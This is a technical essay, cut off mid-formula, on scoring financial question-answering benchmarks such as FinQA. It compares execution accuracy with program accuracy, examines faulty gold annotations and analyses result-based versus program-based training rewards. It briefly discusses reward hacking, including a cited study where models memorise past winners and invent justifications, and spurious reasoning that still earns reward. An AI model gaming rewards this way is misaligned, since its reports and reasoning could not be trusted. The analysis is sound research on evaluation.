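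In one result from the competition, program accuracy was higher than execution accuracy on the public test, the reverse of the usual order. Dinh, Ngo and colleagues (2025) reported 84% execution accuracy and 85% program accuracy on that test, and 74% and 69% on the private test. Some public-test programs must have matched the gold program without getting credit for the result. Rounding is a possible cause. The dataset stores the answer to 914 divided by 391 as 2.338, while running the program gives 2.3376, so a scorer that doesn't round both numbers the same way would mark a correct program wrong. Whether or not rounding is the cause, the true rate may not lie between the two public-test scores.

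### FinAgent-RAG and its near-constant gap

*Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* presents FinAgent-RAG, a system that repeatedly searches a collection of reports, calculates an answer and checks whether it needs more information. Its execution accuracy on FinQA was 76.81%. Wizwand's leaderboard *Financial Document QA on FinQA (test)*, which copies results from papers, also lists a program accuracy of 73.58% for the system.

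FinAgent-RAG does its arithmetic in Python, not in FinQA's language. To give it a program score, an evaluator has to convert the Python into a comparable form or judge equivalence in another way. A line such as `(a - b) / b` is easy to convert, but Python code can also round numbers, loop over a table or store earlier results. FinAgent-RAG's program score of 73.58% depends on how the evaluator handled such cases, so it isn't safe to compare it with FinQANet's 58.86%.

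The program scores in Wizwand's comparison are harder to trust because the gap between execution and program accuracy barely changes from system to system. Wizwand lists nine systems, with execution accuracy ranging from 53.27% for a language model with no retrieval to 76.81% for FinAgent-RAG. Their gaps all lie between 2.92 and 3.23 points, and three are exactly 3.07. In the Vietnamese competition, the gaps ranged from 2.66 to 9.93 points.

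The gaps listed for the nine systems typically vary by a tenth of a point, but they should vary more than that even if the true gap were the same for every system. A gap of 3.1 points on 1,147 questions is about 36 questions, and chance would typically move that by about six questions, or half a point. Systems that share a language model and answer the same questions will have more similar gaps than unrelated systems would, so the pattern isn't proof of an error. But Innovation-LLM's gap halved when it added voting to the same model, so a shared model doesn't guarantee a constant gap. Checking the predicted programs would show whether there is an error. For now, these nine pairs of scores are weak evidence about how often either standard is wrong.

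### Reporting execution accuracy alone

Many evaluations of large language models on these datasets now omit program accuracy or leave it out of their main results. The abstract of *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* gives only execution accuracy for FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA, another financial dataset. Cho and colleagues also compare models by execution accuracy in their main results. The Vietnamese competition is an exception. It could report both scores because its rules required every team to submit a program.

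The change happened mostly because a model that answers in prose or with a bare number has no program to compare. This was already true of a few early baselines. Chen and colleagues left the program score blank for a model that generated results directly, and Zhang and Moshfeghi marked it as not applicable for NumNet, which doesn't produce a reasoning program. These were side experiments at the time, but direct answers later became a normal way to test a language model, as in the BloombergGPT evaluation.

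Python creates a different problem, because the calculation is visible but isn't written in the dataset's language, so a program score would require a converter. Researchers can instead run the code and compare its result with the reference answer. Using an interpreter also lets them draw on a model's existing skill with code. GPT-3 did better with ordinary arithmetic notation than with FinQA's language, where it made many grammar errors. Requiring the dataset's notation would partly measure how well a model handles an unfamiliar format.

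The Vietnamese results also suggest that program accuracy unfairly favours systems trained on the annotators' programs, which makes it a poor way to compare them with models that only receive a prompt. Researchers testing whether a general-purpose model can answer financial questions could reasonably leave program accuracy out.

Execution accuracy alone gives only an upper limit on the share of valid derivations, and even that holds only if valid work gets the gold result. A reader can't simply subtract the 2025 gaps to get a lower limit, because they ranged from under 3 points to almost 10 on the same test. Two systems with 80% execution accuracy could have quite different rates of sound reasoning, and a reader can't tell if the report leaves out their programs.

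## What inspected cases and corrected annotations show

Separating valid derivations from lucky ones requires reading the programs. Researchers have read many failed answers and, more recently, many of the gold annotations. They have paid much less attention to the disputed answers, which have the right result but a program that doesn't match the gold one.

### FinQA's 50 errors

Chen and colleagues sampled 50 of FinQANet's errors and sorted them by hand. They put 15% down to the retriever, for example because it had missed facts that the program needed. Half of the rest came from a lack of financial knowledge, such as the meaning of a term. The other half were mainly numerical errors, including long programs, unit conversions and numbers matched to the wrong years. That works out at roughly 42% each, although many cases involved both problems. (15% of 50 is 7.5 cases, so the percentages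 can't be exact.)

All of these categories describe mistakes by the system. None covers a valid program that differs from the gold program, or a mistake by the annotator. Chen and colleagues don't say whether an "error" meant a wrong result or a program that didn't match the gold program. If it meant a wrong result, the sample contains none of the disputed cases. If it meant a non-matching program, about three of the 50 should have had the right result, because FinQANet's program didn't match on 41.14% of questions, including 2.38% of all questions where its result was still right.

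The second meaning seems more likely, since the non-vested shares example is among the error cases even though its result is correct. But the paper doesn't report how many such cases the sample had or how many were valid, and three cases would be too few to estimate a split anyway.

### A gold answer open to dispute

The gold program for the American Water question, "what was the net change in tax positions in 2014?", may be wrong. Its first step gives 17,290, the change in the table's balance over the year. Its second step adds 157, the disputed amount, to reach 17,447.

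The report introduces the table as showing changes in the company's liability "excluding interest and penalties". Below the table, it gives interest and penalties of 157 as of December 31, 2014 and 242 as of December 31, 2013. These are balances on a date, like the 195,237 and the 177,947. Adding one of them to a change over the year mixes two kinds of quantity. If interest and penalties belong in the answer, their change belongs there too, and they fell by 85:

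$$(195{,}237+157)-(177{,}947+242)=17{,}205$$

The gold answer is 242 higher than this because it includes year-end interest and penalties without subtracting those at the start of the year. It would be right if the opening amount had been zero.

Chen and colleagues defend the gold program, explaining that the net change is the sum of the increase and the decrease plus the penalties and interest, and that the model lacks this financial knowledge. The report offers some support for this, because it also describes the interest and penalties as a component of income tax expense, and an expense covers a period. Someone who read the 157 as the charge for 2014 could reasonably add it. But the words "as of" make that reading hard to defend, and the question uses the term "tax positions", which also labels the rows of a table that excludes interest. The best answer is probably 17,290.

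Both scores treat the gold program as correct, so neither can detect the problem:

| Program | Result | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add(53818, -36528), add(#0, 157)` | 17,447 | correct | correct |
| `add(53818, -36528)` | 17,290 | wrong | wrong |
| `subtract(195237, 177947), subtract(157, 242), add(#0, #1)` | 17,205 | wrong | wrong |

The scores agree on every row, so a case like this adds nothing to the gap between them. A looser comparison doesn't help much, because a tolerance of 1% would accept 17,290 (0.9% below the gold answer) and reject 17,205 (1.4% below it) regardless of which answer is better reasoned.

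The disputed answer did not lower FinQANet's score, because its prediction, `subtract(27229, 53818)`, subtracts the 2014 increase from the 2013 increase and is wrong on any reading. It would lower the score of a better system that answers 17,290. If 5% of gold answers were wrong and no system reproduced them, they would account for an eighth of the failures of a system that scores 60% and half the failures of one that scores 90%.

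### Ambiguous questions and wrong programs

When an annotation is faulty, it matters whether the fault is in the question or the program. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a different dataset about long documents, one question asks for a company's "total debt". The filing lists short-term borrowings, current maturities, long-term debt and lease liabilities separately, so the answer depends on which of them count. Rewording the question to cover "all debt plus all lease liabilities" made clear that leases count, but raised doubt about whether to include $41 million of short-term borrowings that appeared only in a note. The final version names the balance sheet lines to include. Of the dataset's 1,082 annotations, 106 were corrected, and 38 of those corrections changed the question but not the answer.

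This suggests checking a disputed gold program by considering whether anyone would naturally ask a question that it answers correctly. For American Water, "by how much did the balance in the table change during 2014?" has one answer, 17,290. To get 17,447, a question would have to ask for the year's net change plus the interest and penalties outstanding at year-end. It is hard to see why an analyst would want that sum, so the program is probably wrong.

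A second FinQA question fails the other way. It asks for the long-term debt due in 2006 as of December 31, 2006, but the table only lists amounts due from 2007 onwards. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, classed it as unsolvable and revised it. Their reference solution divides the 338,501 due in 2011 by total obligations of 3,540,009, which gives 9.562%. That calculation is sensible for finding the share of the debt due in 2011.

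The revised question is also wrong. Tang and colleagues changed both dates to 2011, but the table describes the company's debts at the end of 2006. The new wording still asks for a total value, then requests the answer as a percentage. Corrected annotations need checking too, and *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* makes that easier by publishing each original annotation next to its correction and the reason for the change.

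### How often FinQA's annotations are wrong

Several teams have looked for faulty annotations in FinQA or in datasets derived from it. In *BizBench*, Koncel-Kedziorski, Krumdick and colleagues (2023) turned 5,513 FinQA questions into CodeFinQA, in which each reference solution is a short Python program. They then sorted 100 wrong answers from three language models. Of these, 62 used a wrong number from the report, 49 used a wrong formula, and some did both. Seven involved a question they classed as ambiguous because the answer's format, such as a decimal or a percentage, was unclear.

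In Tang and colleagues' check of the annotations, two graduate students with backgrounds in finance and computer science reviewed each problem, and two holders of the CFA, a professional qualification for investment analysts, settled their disagreements. They changed about one in seven of the 795 CodeFinQA test questions, correcting the answers to 55 (6.9%) and rewording another 58 (7.3%).

The 6.9% may overstate how many calculations were wrong. Some of the 55 corrected answers may only have been in the wrong unit or format, and Tang and colleagues don't count those cases separately.

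The finance professionals who tested FinQA gave answers that differed from the gold result on about 9% of questions. An error rate near 7% in the gold answers is therefore possible, but it would mean that the annotators were wrong in most of those cases. It seems more likely that a few percent of the gold answers are plainly wrong and that a further, larger group of questions is unclear.

CodeFinQA also isn't a random sample of FinQA. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues kept a question only if the rewritten program produced the expected answer, and a third of FinQA's questions were left out of the dataset. This filter should remove some cases in which the recorded answer and the gold program disagree, but it can't remove a case like American Water's, where the two agree and are both doubtful.

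FinQA's original quality control had the same weakness. The annotation software checked that a program's inputs were valid, but it couldn't check whether the calculation made financial sense. In *DOCMATH-EVAL*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2024) had a second annotator check each question written for a new, harder dataset. The second annotators flagged 232 questions as erroneous, equivalent to about 15% of the 1,500 in the finished set. This isn't an estimate for FinQA, but it shows how many errors a second reader can find in work by trained annotators.

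### Scores after correction

Tang and colleagues tested two language models before and after their changes. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before answering, while DeepSeek-V3 doesn't. They made the same kinds of changes to CodeTAT-QA, a helpful comparison drawn from the financial dataset TAT-QA.

| | CodeFinQA (795 questions) | CodeTAT-QA (288 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers corrected | 55 | 19 |
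| Questions reworded | 58 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, before and after | 61.76%, 85.41% | 89.24%, 91.67% |
| DeepSeek-R1, before and after | 60.88%, 87.42% | 89.58%, 93.75% |

The corrections cannot account for all of the rise on CodeFinQA. DeepSeek-V3 answered 188 more questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 211 more, but Tang and colleagues changed only 113 questions. Even if every changed question had gone from wrong to right, at least 75 of V3's gains and 98 of R1's must have had another cause.

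A more lenient comparison can't explain the gains on CodeFinQA, because the team tightened the permitted error from 1% to 0.2%. The most likely explanation is that they also specified units, percentage formats, signs and decimal places, so it was no longer unclear whether an answer should be 0.247 or 24.7. On CodeTAT-QA, the share of corrected answers was almost the same, but the gains were only 7 and 12 questions out of 28 changed, so whatever limited the models on CodeFinQA was much less of a problem there.

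The rise of about 25 points shows that the wording of questions and the expected format can change scores by far more than the usual gap between execution accuracy and program accuracy, but it doesn't measure how many FinQA answers were wrong. The two models also switched order, from V3 leading by 7 questions to R1 leading by 16, but both leads are small enough to be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues cleaned questions from FinQA and TAT-QA for an easier part of *DOCMATH-EVAL*. Their annotators removed questions with incorrect annotations, added a scale such as "in billions", corrected other errors and rewrote the solutions in Python. The description of this process gives no count of the questions removed or corrected, and there is no score on the original questions for comparison.

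Zhao and colleagues list expert accuracy on this set as 91%, which they took from the earlier papers, while the best model in their 2024 tests scored 88.5% on the cleaned questions. Experts might well do better on the cleaned set too, in which case the models were further behind than these figures suggest.

None of these re-annotations comes with program accuracy scores, so the effect of the corrections on the gap between program and execution accuracy is unknown. Correcting a gold program like American Water's should usually raise or lower both scores together. Tang and colleagues also added missing steps to some reference solutions, which could change program accuracy without changing execution accuracy if the new steps introduced different arguments.

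None of the audits covers ConvFinQA's calculations either. Its conversations come from FinQA programs, so they could contain the same mistakes, and a conversation built from two FinQA questions could contain mistakes from either one. But ConvFinQA's annotators wrote a new question for each step, which may have fixed some of these mistakes. For example, 17,447 would be the right answer to a question about the sum of the earlier total and the 157 of interest and penalties.

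### Right results with non-matching programs

None of these papers reports a hand check of predictions that have the right result but don't match the gold program. Koncel-Kedziorski, Tang and their colleagues examined answers scored as wrong because of their results, so their samples excluded wrong programs that happened to produce the right result.

*BizBench* comes closest to acknowledging the problem. Language models wrote some of its reference code, and Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues assumed that a program was correct if its answer matched the expected one exactly or approximately. They warn that this could include programs that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning, but they don't estimate how many.

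A study of the split between valid and spurious programs would need more cases than one system usually provides. Let $s$ be the share of spurious programs among the disputed ones. To estimate it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of questions required is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,s(1-s)}{0.1^2}\le 96$$

FinQANet has only about 25 such questions on the FinQA test set, and Innovation-LLM had 63 in the Vietnamese competition, so researchers would have to pool several systems without counting the same question repeatedly. They should sample about 100 questions from systems trained on gold programs and another 100 from prompted systems, because the two groups probably depart from the gold programs for different reasons.

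Two people with a finance background should judge each program against the question and the full report page before they see the gold program. Otherwise they may treat any departure from it as a mistake. They would need more than two labels, since some outputs contain a number with no calculation, some questions have several reasonable readings, and leaving out an unchanged price could be a valid simplification or an oversight. A third person could settle disagreements, and the study should report how often the first two agreed.

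It would also be worth reading some programs outside the disputed group. Let $v_1$ be the share of valid derivations among matching programs, $v_2$ the share among programs with only the right result, and $v_3$ the share among programs with the wrong result. With execution accuracy $E$ and program accuracy $P$, and leaving aside the rare matching program that fails on its result, the share of questions with a valid derivation is

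$$V=P\,v_1+(E-P)\,v_2+(1-E)\,v_3$$

For FinQANet, $E-P$ is 2.38 points, so the disputed programs can contribute at most that much. Its results are marked wrong on 38.76% of questions. If 7% of those results were valid answers to badly annotated questions, they would add 2.7 points. The 7% is only an illustration, and the true figure is probably lower because FinQANet made so many mistakes of its own. Checking a sample of about 100 results marked wrong would show whether the figure is anywhere near 7%.

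## What happens when each standard is used as a training signal

The disputed programs make little difference to FinQANet's test score, but they could matter more in training, because a model that gets credit for one kind of program will write more of that kind. Researchers can train a model to copy the gold program token by token, reward any program the symbolic check accepts, or reward any program that gives the gold result.

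### Copying the gold program

Systems built for FinQA usually learn by copying. At each step, the model sees the question, the retrieved facts and the gold program so far, and training raises the probability of the next gold token. For a gold program with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and a question $q$, training minimises

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},q)=-\log p(w_1,\dots,w_n\mid q)$$

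This quantity, the *cross-entropy loss*, depends only on the probability of the gold program. Take the two equivalent programs for long-term debt as a share of total debt:

- `multiply(4.7, const_1000), divide(3794, #0)` (gold)
- `divide(3794, 4.7), divide(#0, const_1000)`

If the model gives each of the two programs a probability of 0.5, the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. The loss would be the same if the other 0.5 went to a program that used the wrong year's debt. Training can lower the loss only by taking probability away from the second program, even though that program is correct.

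Copying is therefore stricter than program accuracy, whose symbolic check accepts both programs, because it requires an exact match during training. This needn't do much harm, since a model only needs one correct way to answer each question. The model probably uses some of its training to learn arbitrary choices, such as which of two numbers an annotator happened to add first, but a spurious program gets no credit unless the annotator wrote it.

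### One group of four programs

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A common method for language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to one question and compares their rewards. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-R1*, give the formula for $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and mean reward $\bar r$:

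$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}}$$

$A_i$ is called the *advantage*. Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the question is whether Kellogg's operating profit rose in 2013. Profit was 2,109 in 2011, 2,014 in 2012 and 2,098 in 2013. The model samples four programs, and each receives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

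| Sampled program | Type | Result | Advantage, result matching | Advantage, program matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `greater(2098, 2014)` | gold match | yes | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| `divide(2098, 2014), greater(#0, const_1)` | valid alternative | yes | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| `greater(2109, 2014)` | spurious | yes | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| `greater(2014, 2098)` | wrong | no | −1.73 | −0.58 |

With result matching, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so each "yes" gets $0.25/0.433=0.58$ and the "no" gets $-0.75/0.433=-1.73$. With program matching, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which have a mean of 0.25 and the same standard deviation.

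Result matching encourages comparing the wrong years exactly as much as comparing the right ones. Program matching discourages comparing the wrong years, but it discourages the valid alternative just as much, because `const_1` isn't in the gold program. The model therefore learns to avoid a valid way of testing whether profit rose.

If all four programs had returned "yes", the model would have learned nothing from result matching. Every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero. (Liu and colleagues put a tiny minimum in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) As a model improves, in more groups every program returns the correct answer, and any spurious programs in those groups go uncorrected.

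Over thousands of questions, wrong rejections should affect training more consistently than wrong acceptances. A model that tends to pick the wrong year will sometimes get a yes/no question right by luck, but hardly ever a calculation. The earlier comparisons of two groups of people, and of two trained systems, suggest that about 1% to 2% of invalid derivations reach the gold result, so the same habit would lose reward on nearly all other questions. But a model that adds 1 to a growth rate loses reward every time the annotator wrote the forecast without `const_1`.

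On FinQA's calculations, rewarding a model for matching the correct result should do fairly little harm, while rewarding it for matching the annotated program should push it towards the annotators' style. Both expectations are based on the arithmetic. The rates at which wrong programs reach the right result by luck also come from people and systems that weren't rewarded for results alone, and reinforcement learning could find shortcuts that they didn't use.

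Neither reward helps when the gold program is doubtful. On the American Water question, both would favour 17,447 over 17,290, even though 17,290 is probably the better answer.

### APOLLO's rewrites and result reward

Sun and colleagues tested result matching on FinQA and ConvFinQA and reported both program accuracy and execution accuracy. Their method, APOLLO, starts with a generator that copies gold programs, then widens what counts as correct in two ways.

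One option is to add the rewritten gold programs described earlier to the training data. Swapping the inputs of additions and multiplications gives $2^n-1$ new versions of a program with $n$ such steps, so a program with three such steps yields seven.

The second addition is reinforcement learning. The generator writes a program, and the reward is −2 if the program can't run, −1 if it runs but gives the wrong result, and +1 if it gives the right one. In the Kellogg example, the gold match, the valid alternative and the spurious program would all get +1. Each update uses a single sampled program, so there is no comparison within a group.

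The results are for the FinQA test set and the ConvFinQA development set. The gaps are calculated from the two scores.

| Training of the generator | FinQA execution | FinQA program | Gap | ConvFinQA execution | ConvFinQA program | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 66.95% | 64.62% | 2.33 | 75.64% | 73.13% | 2.51 |
| With swapped inputs | 67.07% | 64.62% | 2.45 | 75.78% | 73.13% | 2.65 |
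| With a constant added and subtracted | 67.25% | 64.95% | 2.30 | 75.82% | 73.54% | 2.28 |
| With a constant multiplied and divided | 67.46% | 65.07% | 2.39 | 75.95% | 73.70% | 2.25 |
| With multiplication or division by 1 | 66.95% | 64.62% | 2.33 | 75.64% | 73.13% | 2.51 |
| With the result reward | 67.36% | 65.14% | 2.22 | 76.14% | 73.61% | 2.53 |
| With rewrites and the result reward | 67.99% | 65.60% | 2.39 | 76.47% | 74.14% | 2.33 |

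Training with the result reward raised FinQA execution accuracy by 0.41 points and program accuracy by 0.52, although the reward did not involve comparing programs with the gold ones. The gap between the two accuracies barely changed on either dataset. It should have widened if training had led the model to produce many more spurious programs, or many more valid ones that the program accuracy check rejects.

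This is mild evidence against the worry that rewarding matching results makes a model write less sound programs. But the model had already learned to copy the annotators, and about 96.5% of its right results on FinQA came from programs that matched theirs, so most of the rewards probably went to programs in the annotators' style. A prompted language model writes more varied programs, so the same reward could change its behaviour more. The experiment also lacks a version trained with program matching as the reward, which is needed to choose between the two standards.

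The gains are small enough to doubt. The result reward alone produces about five more correct results on FinQA's 1,147 test questions, and the full method about twelve. On a test of that size, a score near 67% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Two versions tested on the same questions can be compared more precisely than that, but Sun and colleagues report one figure per version and no spread over repeated runs. No score fell, which is somewhat reassuring, though every row is measured against the same baseline.

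Multiplying or dividing by 1 left all four scores unchanged to two decimal places, which is surprising for a model trained on different data.

In the row for swapped inputs, program accuracy did not fall. It would have fallen if the model had learned to write sums in either order and the scorer compared programs position by position. So either the scorer accepts swapped inputs, as the original definition requires, or the model rarely swapped them.

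Sun and colleagues also say that their training makes programs more diverse. Their example is the debt question, for which several trained models produced different programs, including the equivalent one with two divisions. One question can't show how often this happens. One of the printed programs can't run because its third step refers to its own result, though this may be a misprint.

Most of APOLLO's lead over FinQANet does not come from the new training signal. Its single model beats FinQANet's corrected FinQA score by 6.75 points of execution accuracy, but the version trained only by copying was already 5.71 points ahead. APOLLO also has a better retriever, trained to distinguish the needed facts from other facts that contain numbers.

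### Learning without annotated programs

In *UniRPG*, Zhou, Bao and colleagues (2022) relied much more heavily on results. They trained a program-writing system on TAT-QA without using the annotators' derivations. For each training question, they searched the table and text for programs that fitted a set of templates, and kept every program that produced the gold answer. The search found at least one program for 89% of the training questions, and about eight per question on average.

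Their example shows how such a search can accept a calculation that uses the wrong figures but gives the right answer. A question asks how basic earnings per share changed from 2018 to 2019, and the correct calculation is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06. The next row of the table has diluted earnings per share, a different measure that allows for shares the company may still have to issue. These were 0.52 and 0.46, which also differ by 0.06. The search found a second subtraction whose position in the table fits the diluted figures. Program matching would reject it because the annotator's calculation doesn't use 0.52 or 0.46.

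To limit the damage from such programs, Zhou and colleagues weighted each one by the reciprocal of the number of programs found with the same operations. In the earnings example, each of the two subtractions gets a weight of one half. The weights keep one common type of program from outweighing the others, but they can't distinguish a correct subtraction from a spurious one. Removing the weights lowered exact match on the development set by 2.0 points on average.

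The final answers suffered surprisingly little:

| Model size | Exact match with derivations | Exact match without derivations | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 64.4% | 61.5% | 2.9 |
| Larger | 67.1% | 66.1% | 1.0 |

Zhou and colleagues highlight the larger model's 1.0-point loss. The smaller model lost almost three times as much, or about 48 of the 1,669 test questions. About half of TAT-QA's questions have no written calculation, so the loss on questions that do have one could be twice these averages.

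A plausible explanation is that the right programs follow patterns across questions, while programs that reach the right answer by coincidence vary from question to question. For example, when a question asks about basic earnings, the right figures are in the row labelled "basic". A model trained on thousands of questions can learn this pattern more easily than many unrelated coincidences. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of programs per question. The development score rose at first and then stayed fairly stable, with a peak at ten programs, so the extra programs did no obvious harm.

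The number of spurious programs among the trained model's outputs was not measured, and TAT-QA's scores cover only answers. Answer accuracy on new questions is still useful indirect evidence about the programs, because a model that regularly confused basic with diluted earnings would give wrong answers whenever the two changed by different amounts.

### Keeping code that reaches the gold answer

A newer approach uses results to choose training examples. In *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text*, Dong, Zhao and Chen (2026) had a large language model (the teacher, Qwen2.5-72B) write Python programs, then trained a model with about a tenth as many parameters (the student, Qwen2.5-7B) to imitate them. This kind of training is called distillation.

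They worked with the TAT-QA questions that have a derivation, and proceeded in two rounds:

1. The teacher saw the annotator's derivation while writing its program. Dong and colleagues kept a program only if it ran and gave the exact gold answer, with the right scale (such as thousands or millions). This left 5,190 of 6,603 training examples. The student learned from them without seeing the derivations.
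2. The student then wrote five programs for each question that the teacher had failed. Any program that gave the gold answer joined the training data for another round.

In the better of two versions, the student recovered 979 examples from the 1,413 questions that the teacher had failed. Its exact match on the test questions rose from 84.72% to 87.00%, or 19 more correct answers out of 831. In the other version, the student recovered 781 examples and got about eight more test questions right.

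The two rounds carry quite different risks of spurious code. In the first, the teacher could follow the annotator's calculation, so a program with the right answer was probably sound. In the second, only the result stood between a faulty program and the training data, and the student had five attempts. If each faulty program had a 2% chance of hitting the gold answer, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of five did so would be

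$$1-(1-0.02)^5\approx 9.6\%$$

The 2% figure comes from FinQA systems and may not apply to Python programs for TAT-QA. Many of the teacher's failures may also have been errors of scale or output format, and the student could have answered those questions correctly with valid code.

Dong and colleagues measured a gain in correct answers after the second round, but they didn't isolate the filter's effect because they didn't report results for a student trained on the unfiltered programs. They also didn't report how many of the recovered programs were valid, although they could have compared many of them with TAT-QA's derivations. They left FinQA and ConvFinQA for future work.

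### Answer rewards in financial reasoning models

Many newer financial models reason in prose before answering. Their developers typically fine-tune a general model on worked examples, then use reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. These models often produce no program to check, so the natural choice is to base the reward on whether the final answer matches the reference answer.

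Fin-R1, the seven-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues, applies that standard to questions with definite answers. An output receives one point for following the required format and another if its final answer agrees with the reference, as judged by a second language model, Qwen2.5-Max. Because only the final answer is compared, one that is correct by luck receives the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning.

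Liu and colleagues did check reasoning earlier, when choosing examples for fine-tuning. They kept an example only if its answer was right and another model judged that the reasoning met all seven of their criteria, which include logical consistency, relevance to the task and at least three steps. This goes beyond result matching, but it is a weak test of a financial derivation. The printed prompt has fields for the instruction, the reasoning and the reference answer, but none for the input from the report, so the judging model could easily miss a figure taken from the wrong row.

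They also separated the two stages of training, with up to 1,000 test questions per dataset:

| Training | FinQA | ConvFinQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| Answer reward only | 62.1% | 76.3% |
| Worked examples only | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| Worked examples, then answer reward | 76.0% | 85.0% |

After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with the answer reward added 3 points of answer accuracy on FinQA and 4 on ConvFinQA. Part of this gain may come from the questions used, since this stage included hard ones that the earlier filtering had removed. The figures don't show whether the share of valid derivations also rose.

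Liu and colleagues argue that the answer reward does not measure reasoning and so can produce incoherent output. In their example, a company has a profit of 2 million yuan, 500,000 shares and a share price of 40 yuan, so its price-to-earnings ratio is 10. The model trained only with this reward wrote a jumble of words, including "apple banana", and answered 4.

That answer is wrong, so the accuracy reward would have been zero. The example shows poor training from a weak start, but it doesn't show the reward encouraging bad reasoning. That would require an example of incoherent reasoning that ends in the correct answer, 10. A more telling example comes from the model trained only on worked examples, which works through the steps correctly, reaches 10, and then states the final answer as 100. Result matching gives this no credit, but a check of the calculation would have accepted it.

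*DianJin-R1* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used FinQA only in fine-tuning, with 4,851 worked examples. GPT-4o checked that the answers were right. For a set of Chinese exam questions, it also compared the reasoning with a reference explanation, but it isn't clear that it did this for FinQA, which has no such explanation in the paper's data. The reinforcement learning used 4,096 of the Chinese exam questions, all multiple choice, and rewarded an exact match with the right option.

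The smaller DianJin model, with seven billion parameters, scored 80.28% on FinQA after fine-tuning and 77.72% after the reinforcement learning, or about 29 fewer correct answers. Its scores on the other four benchmarks rose. Zhu and colleagues suspect the change of language caused the drop, since FinQA is in English. The kind of question may also have mattered, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, while a faulty calculation reaches the gold number far less often. This experiment doesn't show what an answer reward on FinQA itself would have done. GPT-4o judged only the final answers, so the FinQA scores don't measure whether the derivations were correct.

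The *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2025) describes rule-based rewards for the reasoning stage of the model's training, intended to enforce both logical and computational correctness. Rules that compare only final figures can show that the figures agree, but checking the logic requires testing the steps too.

*Trade-R1* (2026) attributes reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted, to missing checks on reasoning. It studies trading, where a model can memorise past winners and invent reasons for choosing them. Market returns are noisy, so a badly reasoned trade often makes a profit. The risk is smaller in FinQA, except on yes/no questions, because each calculation has a fixed answer that faulty reasoning rarely reaches.

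## Checks that lie between the two standards

An ideal check would accept the Kellogg forecast written with `const_1` and reject a profit comparison that uses the wrong years. Execution accuracy accepts both programs, and program accuracy rejects both. Other checks could distinguish the two, and researchers have tested the most promising one on questions about tables and databases.

### Running both programs on changed numbers

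A spurious program usually stops giving the right result once the numbers in the report change. An evaluator can use this to test a prediction:

1. Tie each argument in the gold program and the prediction to its place in the report.
2. Put new numbers in those places and leave the constants alone.
3. Run both programs again and compare the results.
4. Repeat with other numbers, and reject the prediction if the results ever differ.

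FinQANet's program for the non-vested shares, which leaves out the price, fails this test. If the evaluator raises the 2010 price from 42 to 45, the gold result becomes about 0.0025, while FinQANet's stays at −0.0643.

The Kellogg forecast with `const_1` passes. If the 2012 profit changes from 2,014 to 2,000, the gold program gives 2,098²/2,000, or 2,200.802. The spreadsheet version calculates a growth rate of 0.049, adds 1 and multiplies by 2,098, which gives the same result. An average written as explicit additions passes too, because the new numbers also go into the table row.

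Re-execution works even if the two programs are in different languages. An evaluator can rerun a Python program with new inputs without converting it to FinQA's notation, as long as it can identify which numbers in the code came from the report.

That first step is the hard one, because a prediction in FinQA's format doesn't show where its numbers came from. If a number appears in several places, the evaluator could try each of them and accept the program if one choice always agrees with the gold program. But this can accept a program from a system that took the number from the wrong year. Requiring systems to name the cell or sentence for each number would be safer. The evaluator also needs a rule for recalculating a converted figure, such as 4700, or an earlier answer, such as 11.8, from the report.

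If a system gives only an answer, the evaluator has no program to rerun. The evaluator could change the report and ask the system again, but this requires another model call, and the system may use a different method the second time.

### How many changes are enough

Two different formulas can still agree on the new numbers by luck. For formulas made of addition, subtraction and multiplication, the *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* limits how often this happens. Such a formula is a polynomial, and its degree $d$ is the largest number of symbols multiplied together in any one term. Let $f$ be the difference between two polynomials of degree at most $d$. If they aren't the same polynomial, and the evaluator draws each number independently and uniformly from a set $S$ of possible values, then

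$$\Pr[f(v_1,\dots,v_m)=0]\le\frac{d}{|S|}$$

With one variable, this holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots. For more variables, pick one of them, $x$, and let $k$ be its highest power in $f$. The coefficient of $x^k$ is a polynomial in the other variables with degree at most $d-k$, so by induction it is zero with probability at most $(d-k)/|S|$. If it isn't zero, at most $k$ values of $x$ make $f$ zero, which adds at most $k/|S|$. The two bounds sum to $d/|S|$.

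Most FinQA programs contain a division, so the evaluator must compare the ratios $P_1/Q_1$ and $P_2/Q_2$. The lemma applies to the cross-multiplied difference $P_1Q_2-P_2Q_1$, whose degree is $d$. If the evaluator draws again whenever a denominator is zero, the limit rises slightly to $d/(|S|-e)$, where $e$ is the degree of $Q_1Q_2$ and $|S|>e$.

For the non-vested shares, with $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the share counts and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the prices, the difference is

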